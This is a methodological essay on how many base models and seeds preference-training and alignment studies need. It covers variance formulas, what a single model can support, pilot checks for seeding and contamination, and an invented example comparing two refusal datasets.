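The minF′ statistic is always smaller than either of the two F values it combines, one calculated across people and the other across items. In one of Schuurman's examples, an effect is significant across people, marginal across items and not significant by minF′ (p = 0.195). Forster and Dickinson found such tests very conservative when the relevant variation is small. Alignment studies would have the same problem if they estimated the variation between models from only a handful of them. With five models, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the average, and with two models it extends 12.7. A second model is a useful check, but two models can rarely establish a general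 effect by statistics alone.

*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) rejects Yarkoni's diagnosis. It argues that nobody can define the full set of ways to test a psychological concept, so it makes no sense to treat a study as a sample from that set, and that researchers should instead test whether a theory's predictions hold. This argument also applies, to some extent, to language models. "All base models" could mean those on a download site today, those that companies use, or those that someone will train in 2028, and the amount of variation between models depends on which group is meant.

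The argument that base models have no well-defined population to sample from best supports using a single model when a study has a theory to test. For example, the claim that pairwise losses perform better because they use less capacity on prompt bias predicts where the advantage should disappear, so a result from one well-chosen model could refute it. The claim that dataset A is better than dataset B makes no such prediction, and if it rests on one model, the lack of a well-defined population doesn't make it more general.

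### How many models and how many seeds

A simple formula shows what more seeds and more models each contribute. Let t be the standard deviation, between models, of the true difference between two procedures, and let s be the standard deviation of single runs on one model. With n seeds per procedure, each procedure's average has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a noise variance of 2s²/n. The model's own deviation adds t². Averaging over k models divides the total by k:

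variance of the estimated average effect = t²/k + 2s²/(kn)

The standard error is the square root of this. For a claim about one model alone, the t² term drops out and the variance is 2s²/n. Here are the results for t = 3 and s = 1:

| Design | Runs | Standard error for models in general | Standard error for the one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 5 seeds per procedure | 10 | 3.07 | 0.63 |
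| One model, 50 seeds per procedure | 100 | 3.01 | 0.20 |
| Five models, 1 seed per procedure | 10 | 1.48 | – |

If the claim is general, spreading ten runs over five models gives less than half the standard error of using one model for all ten. Using ten times as many seeds on one model hardly reduces the error. But for a claim about that model alone, running five seeds on it is already a good design, and spreading the runs over other models would have been a mistake.

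Tuning changes the arithmetic because every new model needs its own search. If the search takes c runs per model, the most efficient number of seeds works out as

n = (s/t) · √c

Suppose c is 24 (12 settings for each of two procedures) and the budget covers 140 runs. The study could then use five models with 2 seeds per procedure, or two models with 23 seeds per procedure.

| Variation | Five models, 2 seeds | Two models, 23 seeds |
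|---|---|---|
| t = 3, s = 1 | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| t = 0.5, s = 2 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

When models differ a lot, it pays to use more of them, and when they respond alike, it pays to run more seeds. A researcher therefore needs at least a rough idea of t, and it depends heavily on what the study compares. These are two differences from Li's maths experiment, in points:

| Comparison | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
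|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO minus DPO | −7.9 | −10.4 | −7.5 | +2.0 |
| IPO minus KTO | +0.7 | +1.1 | not run | +1.1 |

The top row has a standard deviation of 5.4 points, most of which seed noise can't explain. IPO and KTO differ by almost the same amount at every size, which is consistent with no interaction. Both estimates are very rough. With four models, a standard deviation of 5.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 20, and the SimPO row also reflects poor settings and answer formats. Still, the contrast suggests that using one model is easier to justify when a study compares two similar losses than when it compares two very different ones.

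The formula also assumes that the models are independent random draws, which they aren't. Researchers choose models that are popular, easy to download and known to train well. Models in one family share much of their pretraining data, and different families often share web text and learn from answers written by the same larger models. If the effects in any two models have a correlation of ρ, the first term becomes

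t² · (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) / k

In the example with t = 3 and s = 1, five sizes of one family with ρ = 0.6 would give a standard error of 2.55, which is closer to the value for one model than to the 1.48 for five independent models. Nobody has measured ρ for preference training, but a study with five Qwen models provides less evidence about other families than a study with five independent models would.

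### What one model can support

One model, even an unusual one, is enough to prove that an effect can occur, as long as a proper control rules out other causes and the paper doesn't suggest that the effect is common.

One small model can also be enough to refute a general claim. If someone claims that training on human preferences makes models less biased, a single model that becomes more biased is a counterexample. Li and colleagues found such an increase in stereotype bias and used it to argue that RLHF doesn't automatically make a model trustworthy. The counterexample has to meet the claim's conditions, though. If the claim is that the training works only above 13 billion parameters, a failure on Pythia-1.4B doesn't refute it.

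One open model is often the best choice for studying mechanisms, because the work may involve changing individual neurons and retraining many times. The resulting explanation applies to that model and is only a candidate explanation for others, since the toxic neurons that mattered in GPT-2 hardly mattered in Gemma.

Researchers don't need a second model to check the parts of an explanation that concern the data. To explain why RLHF had no clear effect on toxicity, Li and colleagues examined their preference pairs. The preferred answers had an average toxicity score of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18. Li and colleagues suggest that SFT taught the models to copy the toxicity that remained in the preferred answers, and that PPO or DPO then pushed them away from the more toxic rejected ones. The two scores are the same whichever model trains on the pairs, but researchers would have to measure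 how strongly each new model responds to the pairs.

Screening methods on a small model requires less accuracy than ranking them. A developer with 50 candidate methods can try them all on a small model, drop the weak ones and test the rest at the target size. This works as long as the developer keeps the best method. In the chat experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO came first and ORPO third at 3B, but ORPO was best at 8B. Testing the top three at 8B would have found ORPO, while keeping only DPO would have lost 1.5 points. Publishing the small model's results as a ranking is much riskier, especially when the methods are only a point or two apart.

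An effect size measured on one model can serve as a first guess for another, but the interval around that guess has to account for t, which a single-model study can't estimate. Researchers can take a value of t from earlier work on a similar comparison, or report the effect size for their model without extending it to others.

Safety assurances need the most evidence. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations, and the estimate covers only the model tested. Researchers could also draw models at random from a population and give them all the same training. If they test one model and it is safe, the 95% upper limit on the share of the population that the training would fail to make safe is 95%. The limit is 45% if they test five and all are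 safe, and 5% if they test 59 and all are safe. Testing the model that a company will release takes far less work, and tests of small models cannot replace it.

### Checks that catch the common failures

Most of these checks take few resources compared with the main experiment, and the first should be done before it. In a pilot, the researchers run the untrained model and a positive control on every test, then read a few dozen answers. If the untrained model already scores 98%, or scores near zero because it writes its answers in the wrong format, they can change the test before spending the rest of the budget.

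The pilot should also confirm that changing the seed changes the run. Before Li fixed the data shuffler, DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. With s = 0, the variance formula would have given perfect precision for what was really a single run. Comparing the final weights or losses from two seeds takes minutes and would reveal the problem.

A control with meaningless feedback shows how much of a gain comes from the preferences. In reinforcement learning, this means random rewards, which can raise scores considerably on some checkpoints, so the control also needs several seeds. For DPO, researchers can swap the two answers in a random half of the pairs. Training on these random labels should change the model little, so a large change would suggest a fault in the code or the test. Random labels won't reveal whether a model has merely learned to write longer answers.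 Researchers can check for that by training on pairs in which the longer answer is always labeled as preferred. If this works as well as training on the real labels, the study has probably measured a preference for longer answers.

Contamination is harder to rule out with a fixed model, because every run inherits it. Starting both procedures from the same weights doesn't cancel its effect, since one may be better at drawing out memorised answers and win for that reason. If the pretraining data is public, as it is for Olmo, researchers can search it for the test questions. Otherwise they can write new questions, or change the names and numbers in old ones, and see whether the same procedure wins.

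Repeating the main comparison on a second model takes much less work than repeating the whole study. If a study tests 20 losses but the one claim in its abstract involves only two or three, only those need to be run again. Li and colleagues added Llama-7B to their Pythia models for this reason.

Finally, a study should limit its claims to the models and tasks it tested. If DPO beat SimPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the paper should say exactly that, because "DPO beats SimPO" is a prediction about every other model. The abstract and the methods section should both give the model's name, size and starting checkpoint. Li recommends SimPO "at ≥ 7B" with LoRA, but the largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, so "at 7B, on this maths task" would have been more accurate.

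### Two preference datasets on one 1.5B model

Suppose a group wants to compare two sets of preference pairs for training a model to refuse harmful requests. People judged the pairs in dataset A, and a language model judged those in dataset B. The group fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter base model once with SFT, then runs DPO from that checkpoint on each dataset. It tries 12 settings per dataset and repeats the best one for each with five new seeds. At 20 minutes a run, the 34 runs take about 11 GPU-hours and cost $34 at the price in Li's study.

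The invented result is that the model answers safely 71% of the time after training on A and 68% after B, with a standard deviation of one point between seeds. The difference of 3 points has a standard error of 0.63 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.5. If the checks turned up nothing, the group may write:

*Starting from this checkpoint, with equal tuning, DPO on dataset A produced 3 points more safe answers on our test than DPO on dataset B.*

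That claim doesn't require testing a second model. But it covers only one set of test prompts, and Clark's point applies to prompts as much as to models. To cover new prompts of the same kind, the interval would also have to include the variation between prompts.

The group can't claim that A is the better dataset for alignment, that human judgements are better than a model's, or that a 7B model would also gain 3 points. If t is 3 and nothing else is known about the datasets, there is only about a 76% chance that A is also better on another model drawn at random. The claim about human judgements is also unsupported because the study has only one dataset of each kind, and the two may differ in their prompts, their length or the models that wrote the answers. Adding base models wouldn't fix that.

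Suppose the group can do two more runs. Adding a sixth seed for each dataset would reduce the standard error on the original model from 0.63 to 0.58, which is hardly worthwhile. Using the runs on a model from another family, one per dataset, would reduce the standard error for models in general from 3.07 to 2.26. It would also give a direct but noisy estimate for the new model, with a standard error of 1.4.

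What the group learns depends on the outcome:

| A's lead on the second model | What the group can conclude |
|---|---|
| +3 | The direction probably holds on both, and there is no sign of an interaction |
| +1 | Almost nothing new, since noise alone could explain the change |
| −1 | The effect probably differs between the models, but B may not be better on the second |
| −4 | B is probably better on the second model, so the choice of dataset depends on the model |

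Even the best outcome, a lead of exactly 3 points, is modest evidence, because it is about three times as likely if the interaction is zero as it is if t is 3. Two runs are better at exposing a large interaction than at ruling one out, which is useful to a group that wants to find one before publishing.

These readings depend on the settings suiting the new model. Copying them from the old one keeps the added GPU time at 40 minutes for a model of the same size, but a reversed result might then come from a bad learning rate. Repeating the full search would take 24 more runs, or 8 GPU-hours and $24. At 7B, where each run takes six hours, the two extra runs would cost $36 and the search another $432. A sensible compromise is to copy the settings first and search again only if the result changes, although this makes agreement a little easier to find than disagreement.

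The group should choose its second model based on what it wants to conclude. If it's choosing data for a 7B model in the same family, it should test that 7B model. If it wants to recommend dataset A to other developers, a model of similar size with a different pretraining history is more informative, because two sizes from one family could share the property that made A work.
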